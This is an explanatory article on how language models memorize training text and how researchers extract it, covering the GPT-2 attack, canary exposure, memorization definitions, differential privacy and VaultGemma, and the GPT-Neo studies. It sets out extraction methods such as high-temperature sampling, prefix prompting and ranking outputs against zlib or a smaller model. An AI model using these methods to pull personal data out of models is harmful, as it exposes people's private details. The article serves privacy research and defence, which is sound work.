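# Extracting training data from large language models, from GPT-2 to ChatGPT

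## What it means for a language model to memorize its training text

Large language models sometimes output passages of their training text word for word, and some of those passages contain people's names, phone numbers and addresses. Researchers have shown this for small models built for the purpose, for GPT-2 (which OpenAI released in 2019), for models with public training data and for ChatGPT. Memorization needs a careful definition because all language models learn from their training text.

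### Probabilities, decoding and perplexity

A language model processes text as tokens, which may be common words, fragments of rarer words or single characters. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers used to compute these probabilities, so that the token that came next in the training text gets a higher probability. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, who attacked GPT-2 in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), observed that the best solution to this task, taken literally, is to store which token follows each sequence of tokens in the training data.

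The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it:

$$\Pr(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\Pr(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

The probability that a model generates a passage word for word is the product of the probabilities it gives each token, so it shrinks quickly as the passage gets longer. If each token of a 50-token passage has a probability of 0.5, the whole passage has about one chance in $10^{15}$. At 0.9 per token it has about one chance in 200, and at 0.99 about a 60% chance. A long passage is therefore likely to appear word for word only if the model gives almost every token a probability close to 1.

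To write text, a program picks a next token, appends it and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so one prompt always yields the same text. Random sampling draws a token according to the probabilities, often from only the 40 or so most probable, so the text varies from run to run. The choice of method affects what a test for memorization finds. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *How much more extraction risk do we find when we count near-verbatim*, gave the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's first Llama model the start of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. The greedy continuation matched the book except at the very end, where it had an ellipsis in place of a full stop, so a greedy test that requires an exact match records a failure. But the exact text had a probability of 0.143, which means sampling would produce it about once in seven tries.

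Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, averaged over its tokens:

$$\mathcal{P}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \Pr(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 20 means the model did about as well as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely tokens at each step. A perplexity near 1 means it predicted almost every token. The quantity inside the outer brackets is the loss, which training reduces. Memorized passages have low perplexity, but so does a list of the numbers from 1 to 100. Here, a passage counts as memorized if the model assigns it a higher probability than its general predictability explains.

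### Why researchers expected little copying

Before 2020, the accepted warning sign of memorization was overfitting, where a model does much better on its training data than on new data. Large language models hardly overfit. Developers removed duplicate documents, trained on up to nearly a terabyte of text, often in a single pass, and found almost the same loss on training text as on new text. Even GPT-2, which was trained on its 40 gigabytes of text about 12 times, had a training loss only about 10 percent below its loss on new text. Carlini and colleagues illustrate the prevailing view that these models memorized little with a 2020 comment to the US patent office by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, which described the likely copying of any given work as "at most, *de minimis*", meaning too little to matter.

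The weak point of this argument is that loss is an average, so it can hide the memorization of individual passages. Suppose a model is trained on a million passages and has a loss of 3.0 on new text, a perplexity of about 20. If it has learned 1,000 of the training passages almost by heart, with a loss of 0.1 on each, and does no better on the rest than on new text, its average training loss is 2.997. That gap of a tenth of a percent would be easy to overlook. By the same arithmetic, a 10 percent gap like GPT-2's would leave room for about 100,000 memorized passages. Real losses don't split this cleanly, but the absence of overfitting is still poor evidence that a model hasn't memorized text, even though overfitting is good evidence that it has. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) makes the same point from later experience, since large models memorize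 text even after heavy removal of duplicates.

### Secrets planted in small models

Experimental evidence against the overfitting argument already existed. In *The Secret Sharer* (2018, published 2019), Carlini, Liu and colleagues planted artificial secrets in training data and looked for them in the trained models. In the simplest experiment, they added one sentence, "My social security number is 078-05-1120", to 5 megabytes of financial news. They trained a character-by-character model with about 600,000 parameters on this text and stopped training when its predictions on new text were best. When they gave the model the sentence up to "078-", greedy decoding produced the remaining digits.

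To measure the effect they used canaries, sentences of a fixed form with a random filling, such as "The random number is 281265017". Nine digits allow a billion fillings. After training, the team ranked all billion versions by the probability the model gave them, and defined

$$\text{exposure}=\log_2|\mathcal{R}|-\log_2(\text{rank})$$

where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of possible fillings and rank 1 is the most probable. A canary in the middle of the list has an exposure of 1, and one at the top has an exposure of about 30. The planted number came first. It was some 15 times as probable as the runner-up, which differed from it by one digit. General predictability can't explain that, because every rival sentence had the same form and equally random digits.

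The same canary shows that greedy decoding can miss a memorized string. After "The random number is", the model's most probable next digit was 0, so greedy decoding from that prompt would not have produced a secret that begins with 2. A search that always extended the most probable partial string recovered a nine-digit canary in about 100,000 queries, while trying every number would have taken a billion.

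Training for too long did not cause the memorization. On a small sample of the news text, exposure peaked at the tenth pass, when the loss on new text was lowest, and further training did not raise it. The model was also not simply a compressed copy of the news text. When the team cut each parameter to 8 bits, the canary still ranked first, although the whole model took up only about 0.6 megabytes, compared with 1.7 for the compressed text.

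Planted secrets are artificial, so Carlini and colleagues also trained models on the mail of individual employees of Enron, the energy company whose emails a US regulator published. The team tested ten credit card and social security numbers that appeared in the mail, and their search recovered three. The results were more reassuring for Google's Smart Compose, which suggests sentence endings in Gmail and was trained on billions of word sequences. The team found no measurable memorization of very rare canaries. Even a canary they inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10, far too low for them to extract it.

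This left the question of large models open. A small model trained for many passes over a small dataset could memorize a single sentence, but Smart Compose suggested that a large volume of data might weaken the effect. Even so, *Secrets Everywhere* (2026), a study of models that predict people's movements, reports that exposure has influenced audits of production systems.

### Three definitions and one phone number

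*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorization, which is a fact about the model, from extraction, which is a fact about its outputs. The two are often confused, but a model may have memorized a passage that no known prompt makes it produce. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) also argues that memorization happens during training, so copied output is evidence of memorization that has already occurred. The main studies still define memorization by a model's outputs, because outputs are what they can test.

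An invented example helps distinguish the definitions of memorization. A model's training data includes a village choir's web page with the line "For rehearsal times ring Marta Quill on 555-0142".

The GPT-2 paper calls a string ***k*-eidetic memorized** if someone can extract it by prompting the model and it appears in at most *k* training documents. Suppose the model outputs Marta's phone number, which appears only on a choir's web page. The number is 1-eidetic memorized, even if the page repeats it forty times, because the definition counts documents. If three other sites had copied the page, *k* would have to be at least 4. The count is a rough guide to privacy, since a number on one page may be private, unlike a bank's hotline that appears on 5,000 pages.

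**Extractable memorization.** Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, who attacked ChatGPT in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), call a training passage extractable if an adversary without access to the training data can construct a prompt that makes the model output it. For example, someone who has never seen the choir's page types a few words from an unrelated website, and the model outputs Marta's line. This definition is the closest to a real leak, but it is awkward to test because the attacker still has to find out whether the line is training text or a plausible invention.

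Read literally, the definition also allows a prompt that contains the number and asks the model to repeat it. The GPT-2 team noticed this problem, found no simple rewording that fixed it, and used short prompts. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tighten the definition by requiring evidence that the model does better on the passage than on similar text it wasn't trained on, and by requiring that the passage appear within a realistic number of queries. The second requirement excludes many passages. In their tests, a passage with a probability of $10^{-21}$ can qualify as memorized, but producing it at a thousand queries a second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

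To test for **discoverable memorization**, the tester takes a passage from the training data, splits it into a prefix and a suffix, and gives the model the prefix. If "For rehearsal times ring Marta Quill on" makes greedy decoding return the true suffix, "555-0142", the number is discoverable. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) used this test but called such text "extractable". The later name distinguishes it from text that an outsider could extract without the training data. Nasr and colleagues treat discoverable memorization as an upper bound on extraction, reasoning that an attacker is unlikely to have a better prompt than the original text. The bound isn't strict, because greedy decoding can miss text that sampling would produce, as the *Gatsby* passage shows.

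### Why a match must run to 50 tokens

Marta's number alone would not count in the later large-scale studies, which require an exact match of at least 50 tokens because shorter matches can happen by accident. To choose that length, Nasr and colleagues compared the largest training datasets with news articles that journalists wrote after those datasets were created. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe. They also discarded repetitive output such as lists of numbers. Fifty tokens are about 37 words by Cooper's estimate, although Carlini and colleagues found an average of only 25 words in a dataset that includes computer code.

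A later experiment by Cooper and colleagues supports this caution. They gave OLMo 2, an open model with public training data, the openings of Wikipedia passages. It generated the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.5 percent of passages in its training data and about 1.8 percent of passages from articles newer than that data, so roughly a quarter of the 10-token matches were not evidence of memorization. At 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74 percent and almost zero.

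The 50-token rule uses length as a proxy for improbability, which works poorly for short private information such as phone numbers. A blind guess at a random seven-digit number is right once in ten million tries, so a correct number next to the right name can be better evidence of memorization than a much longer run of stock phrases. Studies that follow the rule count the number only when it is part of a longer match, so they will miss short secrets that a model has memorized.

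### Extraction and membership inference

Membership inference has a narrower goal than extraction. Someone who already has Marta's line tests whether the model trained on it by checking whether its perplexity is suspiciously low. *SoK* (Hartmann, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, notes that a successful attack implies that the model has memorized something about the record, but doesn't reveal what. Confirming membership can still do harm. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model trained on clinical data, where membership could disclose a person's disease.

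In an extraction attack, the attacker generates a large amount of text, then uses membership inference to pick out the samples that look like training data. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) predicts that most modern models train on too much data for membership inference to be reliable on the average passage. It can still work for extraction, which only requires it to identify some of the training passages.

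### Public text out of context

Marta's number was on the open web, so it is fair to ask what harm a model does by repeating it. The usual answer draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), which ties privacy to the norms of the setting in which information moves. Sharing information that is proper in one setting can therefore violate privacy in another. Brown and colleagues list five features of an information flow: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it passes. A change in any of these can change what people may expect. The choir gives Marta's number to people who want to sing. A chatbot that gives it to a stranger looking for a plumber has changed the sender, the recipient and the terms.

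Carlini and colleagues found that GPT-2 output one person's contact details, which had been posted online for a software project, without any mention of the project. In another sample, the model combined two memorized fragments and attributed a real 2013 murder to one of the victims of a 2016 nightclub shooting. No training document contained that accusation, so no definition based on exact copying covers it. Some of the output came from pages that their owners had since taken down, so taking down a page does not remove its text from a model already trained on it.

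The harm in these cases was limited, since the team could still find what they extracted with a search engine. In reply to the general argument, Brown and colleagues say that available text is not always meant for the public. People post other people's details to hurt them, and they write on social media for their acquaintances. Deleting one's own messages doesn't help much, because friends repeat the information in theirs. Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train only on text that its writers explicitly produced for public use. Marta's case is unclear even under that rule, because the choir published her number for everyone, but for one purpose.

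Exact-match counts can't settle such cases, because a software licence and somebody's home address each add one to the total. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) argues that research on language models often borrows the vocabulary of contextual integrity but neglects its core, which is a judgement about roles, values and purposes.

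## Extracting text from GPT-2 without seeing its training data

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. It described how it gathered the pages but never released the collection. This made GPT-2 a convenient target for Carlini and colleagues, because anything they extracted would already be on the web, and they could not build their prompts around text they knew to be in the data. They could send prompts and read the output and token probabilities but could not see the parameters, which is roughly the access a customer has to a model over the internet. They did not target any particular person or document.

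### Generating 600,000 samples

The team first gave the largest GPT-2 model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, only the marker that opens a document. They drew each next token from the 40 most probable, stopped at 256 tokens, and repeated this 200,000 times. They then sorted the samples by perplexity. Those with the lowest perplexity included the full text of the MIT licence, which is a standard software licence, and the user guidelines of Vaughn Live, a streaming site. The model had memorized these texts, but they probably appeared in the training data many times. The samples were also repetitive, and several hundred were copies of the Vaughn Live guidelines.

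For more variety, the team made another 200,000 samples with a high starting temperature. Temperature is a number $t$ that divides the model's raw score $z_i$ for each token before the scores become probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{\exp(z_i/t)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/t)}$$

A temperature of $t=1$ leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, while $t=10$ makes them much closer to equal, so unlikely tokens come up often. The team lowered $t$ from 10 to 1 over the first 20 tokens so that a sample could start somewhere unusual and then follow a memorized passage without an unlikely token interrupting it.

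The researchers started each of the last 200,000 samples with 5 to 10 tokens of text from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They chose this source over pages linked from Reddit to limit the overlap with GPT-2's training data. Some overlap may remain, but prompts this short contain little of that data.

### Ranking by comparison

Ranking samples by perplexity alone tends to put repetitive text above rare memorized passages. After "I love you. I love you. I love you." almost any language model will give the next "I" a probability near 1, whether or not the phrase was in its training data, because the pattern is already in the context.

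The remedy is to measure how predictable the text is in some other way, and to look for samples that GPT-2 predicts better than that measure would suggest. One comparison uses the smallest GPT-2, which trained on the same data but has less than a tenth of the parameters and so less room for rare passages. Another uses zlib, a standard compression program that shortens text by replacing repeated strings with references to earlier ones. The scores are

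$$S_{\text{small}}=\frac{\log \mathcal{P}_{\text{largest}}}{\log \mathcal{P}_{\text{smallest}}}\qquad\qquad S_{\text{zlib}}=\frac{\log \mathcal{P}_{\text{largest}}}{\text{compressed size}}$$

and a low value is suspicious in both cases. The following numbers are invented to show the effect:

| Sample | Perplexity, largest GPT-2 | Perplexity, smallest GPT-2 | Compressed size | $S_{\text{small}}$ | $S_{\text{zlib}}$ × 1,000 |
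|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I love you" over and over | 1.3 | 1.4 | 30 bytes | 0.78 | 8.7 |
| The choir page with Marta Quill's number | 2.0 | 20 | 500 bytes | 0.23 | 1.4 |
| Fluent text that the model made up | 12 | 18 | 520 bytes | 0.86 | 4.8 |

The repeated phrase ranks first by perplexity, but both comparisons rank the choir page first. The repeated phrase drops because the smallest model predicts it almost as well as the largest does, and because it compresses to almost nothing.

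The comparisons favour different kinds of text. The smallest GPT-2 has probably also memorised a licence that occurs thousands of times in the training data, so $S_{\text{small}}$ ranks it lower. But zlib only shortens what repeats within the sample, so it compresses a famous text no better than an obscure one. The results fit this explanation. Comparison with the smallest GPT-2 found 13 random-looking strings, such as identifier codes, while the zlib score found only one and mostly turned up common text.

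The team also compared the largest model's perplexity on each sample with that of a medium-sized GPT-2. They made another comparison with the largest model's perplexity on the same sample in lower case, since a memorized headline becomes much less probable without its capitals. The last score was the lowest perplexity in any window of 50 tokens, which can reveal a memorized fragment inside invented text.

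### What the team found

With plain perplexity, that makes six scores for each of three sets of samples, or 18 combinations. From the top 1,000 samples in each, the team picked 100 that were not near-duplicates, favouring the highest ranks. One of four authors then searched the web for each of the 1,800 candidates and looked for a page that matched a substantial part of it exactly. OpenAI checked the candidates against the real training data, by testing whether all the three-word sequences in a passage occurred close together there. (The later attack on ChatGPT automated the search.)

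The total was 604 different memorized passages, about a third of the candidates. The hits per 100 candidates were:

| Ranking score | Document marker only | High starting temperature | Web text as prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 9 | 3 | 39 |
| Smallest GPT-2 | 41 | 42 | 58 |
| Medium GPT-2 | 38 | 33 | 45 |
| zlib | 59 | 46 | 67 |
| 50-token window | 33 | 28 | 58 |
| Lower case | 53 | 22 | 60 |

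The gain from comparison is largest in the first column, where zlib raised the yield from 9 to 59 on the same 200,000 samples.

A more recent benchmark found almost no such gain. In *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025) gave GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, the first 50 tokens of each of 1,000 training passages. They generated 20 continuations per passage and used eleven scores to choose among them. Choosing by likelihood, which ranks these continuations the same way as perplexity, found the true one for 50.8 percent of passages, compared with 50.1 percent for the zlib score and 51.0 percent for the best score.

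This is consistent with the GPT-2 result because the task is different. Twenty continuations of one prefix are all the same kind of text, so zlib has little to correct, and the benchmark did not include comparison with a smaller model. The choice of score mattered somewhat more for deciding whether a chosen continuation was correct. Likelihood ranked a correct continuation above an incorrect one 82.6 percent of the time, compared with 87.9 percent for the best score, which measures how much the true prefix raises the probability of the continuation.

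Most of the text extracted from GPT-2 was harmless, such as news (109 passages) and log files (79). But 46 passages named people in text other than news, and 32 contained contact details, 16 for businesses and 16 for private individuals.

The count of 604 is a lower bound, and the true number is probably much higher. The team inspected only 1,800 of 600,000 samples, and small changes to a prompt greatly affected how much memorized text GPT-2 produced. With greedy decoding, it produced the first 25 digits of pi from the prompt "3.14159" and the first 799 from "pi is 3.14159". Reusing the same short prompt did not reliably reproduce any of the 273 passages found with web prompts, but supplying all the text that came before the passage reproduced nearly all of them.

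### The Reddit links

The team used one page in the training data to estimate how often a string must occur before GPT-2 memorizes it. The page was a long list of Reddit links on Pastebin, a site for sharing plain text. Many links recurred because many users had commented on the same thread. Each link ended in a six-character code and a title. The team gave three sizes of GPT-2 the beginning that all the links shared and drew 10,000 continuations from each.

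The largest model produced all ten listed links that occurred 33 times or more, and none of the three that occurred 17 times or fewer. The medium model produced four links, and the smallest produced none. When the team also supplied the six-character code and searched more thoroughly for probable continuations, the medium model produced four more and the smallest produced one, which occurred 359 times. Later studies measured these effects of size and repetition in better-controlled experiments.

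The cut-off for these links could be anywhere between 18 and 32 occurrences, because no link in the published list fell in that range. The team also extracted at least one other string that occurred only 10 times, so 33 is not a general threshold.

### One document, many occurrences

Carlini and colleagues state in their abstract that the attack works even though each sequence is in just one training document. But a sequence can occur many times in one document. They list nine random strings that each occur in a single document, and these appear 10 to 311 times within it. GPT-2 was trained on its data about 12 times over, so even the rarest of these strings came up about 120 times during training. Email threads often repeat text this way because every reply quotes the earlier messages. The team found memorized links that had been repeated like this in a set of leaked emails.

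The experiment therefore shows that GPT-2 can memorize text found in only one document, but not that it memorized any text that appeared only once. Removing duplicate documents, as OpenAI did, does not remove repetition within a document.

Al Sahili and colleagues came closer to testing that. They fine-tuned two small open models on Enron emails and then prompted them with the text before each phone number. For numbers in emails that appeared only once in this data, Llama 3.2 1B returned the correct digits in 33.5 percent of cases and Qwen 2.5 1.5B in 44.8 percent. But both models still saw each of these emails three times, because training made three passes over the data. They may also have seen some of the numbers before fine-tuning, since the Enron emails have been public for years.

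### Differential privacy and the question of what a record is

The main defence that Carlini and colleagues discuss is differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any single record can change the model. Take two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and let $M(D)$ be the model that results from training on $D$. Training is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible models,

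$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

A small $\varepsilon$ gives a strong guarantee, and $\delta$ allows a tiny chance that the guarantee fails. To get this guarantee, developers compute how each record would change the parameters, cap the size of that change, combine the changes from a large batch of records, and add random noise. The noise hides what any one record contributed, but the model can still learn patterns that many records share.

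The guarantee depends on what counts as a record. If developers know who wrote what, they can treat all of one person's text as a single record, but web pages don't come with that information. A person's details may be on several pages, so treating each page as a record may not fully protect them. In *Does GPT-2 know your phone number?*, a post by four members of the team, Wallace, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) report that the contact details GPT-2 reproduced for one person were on six pages. To protect that person properly, a developer would have to find all six and merge them into one record. Wallace and colleagues saw no clear way to do this at scale, especially as one page can hold information about many people.

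Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 2, and a model that was not trained on Marta Quill's seven-digit number would produce it once in ten million tries. If the number is in one record, training on that record can raise the chance to at most about 7.4 in ten million, since $e^2\approx 7.4$ and $\delta$ is negligible. If it is in $k$ records, the exponent becomes $k\varepsilon$, so with six records the limit is $e^{12}$ in ten million, or 1.6 percent. With nine, the limit exceeds 100 percent and the guarantee no longer rules anything out. These are worst-case limits, so the real risk may be far lower.

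### VaultGemma

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters trained with differential privacy from the start. The model's technical report, *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), gives an $\varepsilon$ of at most 2 and a $\delta$ of at most $1.1\times10^{-10}$. The protected record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, which may be a piece of a long document or several short documents joined together. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and repeated sequences count as separate records under the guarantee.

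Sinha and McKenna (2025), in a Google post also titled *VaultGemma*, explain that in practice the model essentially cannot supply a fact that occurs in only one sequence, though it can generally supply one that occurs in many. They add that protection by user would be better wherever developers can tell whose data is whose. The GPT-2 team's doubt about web data is therefore still unresolved.

Within those limits, the model did well in Google's own test. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues tested about a million training passages for discoverable memorization, using 50-token prefixes and suffixes. They detected no memorization, even when they allowed small differences. The test could detect it, since every Gemma model trained without differential privacy showed some.

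In the workshop paper *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026) object that a uniform sample consists mostly of passages that no model is likely to memorize. They tested VaultGemma on 14,460 passages from an extraction benchmark whose makers had chosen fairly easy targets. It completed 7.6 percent of them exactly, against 10.9 percent for Gemma 2 2B, a larger model trained without differential privacy. In one case it completed a cryptographic hash, which it could hardly have guessed. The benchmark passages come from the Pile, a public dataset, but Google has not released VaultGemma's training data, so nobody outside Google can check how often they appear in it. If they appear many times, the completions are compatible with the differential privacy guarantee.

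Diwan and colleagues also tried 200 prompts such as "You can call Alice at", and report that two of the outputs contained details of real people. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. They combined six templates with ten first names and used greedy decoding, so there were at most 60 different prompts, each with one fixed output. In the example they publish, they confirmed the person's employer and that the email address exists, but only the country code of the phone number. A model can also produce a real work email address by combining a common name with an employer's domain. The team acknowledge that they cannot confirm any of these details were in the training data.

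The protection makes models less capable. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues rated VaultGemma as comparable to unprotected models from about five years earlier. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it scored 11.2 percent, compared with 39.8 for Gemma 3 1B and 6.0 for a GPT-2 of similar size. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had models write encyclopedia articles from their titles and used an automatic checker to measure the share of claims that the real articles supported. On science topics, VaultGemma averaged 39.5 percent and Gemma 3 1B 50.4. GPT-2 averaged 39.1, although the real articles did not exist when OpenAI trained it.

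The method causes some loss of this kind because noise that hides a rarely mentioned phone number also hides a rarely mentioned fact. Ramesh and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 on invented facts about the capitals of fictional places. With $\varepsilon$ at 13 or below, the model didn't learn even the facts that appeared 60 times in each of 15 training passes. VaultGemma learned some facts at an $\varepsilon$ of 2, probably because its dataset of 13 trillion tokens repeats common knowledge far more often.

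## Measuring memorization in models whose training data is public

The attack on GPT-2 found 604 memorized passages but could not show how many it had missed. When the training data is public, a researcher can test any passage in it for discoverable memorization by prompting the model with the passage's prefix and checking whether greedy decoding produces the exact suffix. In 2022, *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, by Carlini and colleagues, applied this test on a large scale to four GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. All four were trained on the Pile, about 800 gigabytes of web pages, books, code and other text.

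### A sample weighted toward repeated text

The team used training passages of up to 500 tokens. The last 50 tokens were the suffix, and everything before them was the prefix.

Testing the whole Pile would have taken one graphics processor more than 30 years, so the team used a sample. Heavily repeated text is rare, and a plain random sample would have contained almost none. The team therefore grouped passages by how often they occur and drew 1,000 of each length from every group. The sample has as many passages that occur 724 to 861 times as passages that occur 6 to 8 times. To count the repeats, the team built a suffix array, an index that sorts every position in the dataset by the text that starts there, so that identical passages are side by side.

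This sample is useful for comparing memorization across models and levels of repetition, but a model that completes 40 percent of it has not memorized anywhere near 40 percent of the Pile.

### Size, repetition and context

Each tenfold increase in parameters raised the share of passages completed by 19 percentage points, or about 6 points per doubling. The four models fit this trend almost exactly, but the largest is only about 50 times the size of the smallest, and the trend can't continue indefinitely. The model with 1.3 billion parameters completed 40 percent of the passages, so at this rate a model with about 2 trillion parameters would complete all of them.

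Larger models failed to reproduce some passages that smaller ones had memorized. The smallest model completed 293 passages that the largest missed. One training text broke off mid-word at "United Kingdo", and the smallest model reproduced the error. The larger models corrected it, so the exact-match test scored their output as a failure.

*Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) supports the size trend with a more recent experiment. It compares Llama 3.2 models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, trained under the same conditions, and reports that the smaller one memorized less.

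Memorization also rose steadily with repetition, as a few Reddit links had suggested for GPT-2. The GPT-Neo models seldom completed passages that occurred only a few times in the training data. Among passages that occurred 100 times, the 2.7-billion-parameter model completed 53.6 percent when given 150 tokens of context.

Longer prefixes also increased extraction. The 6-billion-parameter model completed 33 percent of passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65 percent when given 450. Carlini and colleagues found that, with prefixes of equal length, the model did equally well on passages from 100 to 500 tokens long, so the increase wasn't due to long documents being easier to memorize. A short prefix may also fit several training documents. For passages repeated 100 times, 15.8 percent of outputs matched the expected ending, but 32.6 percent occurred somewhere in the Pile, so some of the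 outputs counted as failures were memorized text with a different ending.

Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, found the same effect of prefix length in three open models tuned to follow instructions. Putting another document before the prefix, as a search-assisted chatbot might, changed the result mainly for borderline passages. They set a low threshold, counting a 32-token ending as memorized if its probability exceeded about one in nine million.

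### How much of the Pile

To estimate how much the models had memorized, Carlini and colleagues also drew 100,000 passages from the Pile uniformly at random. Given 950 tokens of context, the largest GPT-Neo, with 6 billion parameters, completed 7 percent of them and the smallest completed 4 percent. The largest GPT-2, which was not trained on the Pile, completed 2 percent. From these tests and others with shorter prefixes, the team concluded that the largest GPT-Neo can complete at least 1 percent of the Pile, or about 8 gigabytes of text, that GPT-2 can't.

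In the random sample of ordinary text, measured memorization with a long prefix was only 3 points higher for a model nearly 50 times larger, well below the 19-point figure.

### Other models and deduplicated data

The team expected the trends to carry over to other model families, but only the size trend clearly did. Google's T5 models learn to fill gaps in a text, so the team removed 15 percent of each passage's tokens and counted the passage as memorized if the model restored them all. A T5 model with 3 billion parameters had memorized only 3.5 percent of the passages that occurred 100 times in its training data.

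More repetition did not always mean more memorization in T5. Passages that occurred 138 to 158 times in the training data were easier for it to predict than passages that occurred 159 to 196 times. Many in the first group were mostly blank space, which any model can predict.

Meta's OPT models memorized far less of the Pile than GPT-Neo. Even the OPT model with 66 billion parameters completed a smaller share of its passages than the smallest GPT-Neo. Meta had trained OPT on a deduplicated dataset that only partly overlaps with the Pile. Without access to that dataset, Carlini and colleagues could not tell whether careful cleaning had reduced memorization or the different data had only changed which passages the models memorized.

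A better test of deduplication compared 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on two versions of C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. One version was intact, and the other had been deduplicated by removing every 50-token string that occurred more than once. Among passages that occurred fewer than 35 times in the intact version, deduplication cut the share memorized from 3.6 to 1.2 percent. It helped with passages repeated up to about 100 times but not with those repeated more often, and passages repeated at least 408 times were still memorized the most.

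The team explains that no practical filter catches every duplicate. For example, if a thousand companies use the same privacy notice under their own names, many near-copies remain after filtering. Deduplication therefore lowers the risk for most text but, unlike differential privacy, sets no limit on the remaining risk.

### Memorized or merely predictable

A larger model might complete more passages because it is better at predicting text in general, so GPT-2 served as a control. On the weighted sample, GPT-2 completed about 6 percent of passages, compared with 40 percent for the GPT-Neo model of similar size, and larger versions of GPT-2 did little better than smaller ones. Most of what GPT-2 completed was number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases.

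This is good evidence that GPT-Neo had memorized most of what it completed, though the control is imperfect. GPT-2 was trained on a different mix of text, so part of the gap may reflect how much material such as computer code each model was trained on. But if GPT-2's web data shared some passages with the Pile, the 6 percent baseline is too high.

In 2025 two groups questioned whether completing a passage proves that a model was trained on it. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch and collected the 50-token passages whose second half the models could produce when given the first. They deleted every exact copy of those passages from the training data and trained new models, which still completed up to 40 percent of the deleted passages.

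When the team searched the training data for a few of these, chosen at random, they found near-duplicates in every case. A stricter filter, which removed any text that shared five consecutive tokens with a target, left about 1 percent. What remained was mostly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. Many of the passages in such experiments are boilerplate. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeated the experiment with a small OLMo 2 model, reports that many of the completed texts were software licences.

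Liu and colleagues also showed that a model can assemble a text from damaged copies. They made many copies of a post of about 250 tokens, replaced about half the tokens in each with random ones, and trained existing models on the results. Even a model with half a billion parameters then reproduced the original post. If fifty websites had copied Marta Quill's line with small changes, deleting the exact original from the training data would not prevent a model from memorizing her number.

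In *How much do language models memorize?*, John Morris and colleagues make the more general objection that a model may produce a string because it generalizes well. They trained models on carefully deduplicated web text. With very little data, the models completed every training passage from a 32-token prefix. As the dataset grew, the completion rate fell until it nearly equalled the rate on passages the models had never seen, so generalization explained all the remaining completions in this setting.

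Limited storage helps explain this. Morris and colleagues estimate that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could store about 3.6 gigabytes, but Meta trained a model of that size on about 7 terabytes of text. Real training sets do contain repeated text, however, and GPT-Neo's memorization was concentrated there.

### Matched comparisons

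In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues reply that completions are valid evidence if researchers calibrate them. In a matched comparison, the researcher runs the same test on passages the model trained on and on similar passages it can't have seen. The unseen passages, or controls, show how far predictability alone can take the model. With $N$ controls, each training passage gets the value

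$$\hat p=\frac{1+\text{number of controls that score at least as high}}{N+1}$$

where the score is the probability of the ending given the prefix. A passage that outscores all of 999 controls gets 0.001. If the controls are truly comparable, an unseen passage would do that well at most once in a thousand tests.

The method also rules out trick prompts, which can make a model output text it hasn't memorized. Other researchers had searched for short prompts that make a model output a famous remark by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, and counted success as a sign of memorization. Cooper and colleagues reproduced this with Llama 2, then did the same with a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, years after the model was trained.

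In the Wikipedia test with OLMo 2, predictability could explain about 24 percent of the 10-token matches but almost none of the 50-token ones. The model completed only one 50-token ending thought to be unseen, and that text turned out to be in the training data. When the team scored passages by probability and allowed one false positive in a thousand, the estimated share of memorized passages was 2.64 percent with 50-token endings and 1.06 percent with 10-token endings, even though the longer endings produced fewer matches.

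The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Cooper and colleagues object that the earlier experiments treated text as unseen although near-copies were in the training data, but Liu and colleagues had reported such near-copies themselves. Morris and colleagues in effect ran a matched comparison, with a negative result for small models on clean data. These points undermine studies that count short matches and have no control, but they don't overturn the GPT-Neo results, where the model trained on the Pile did far better than the one that wasn't.

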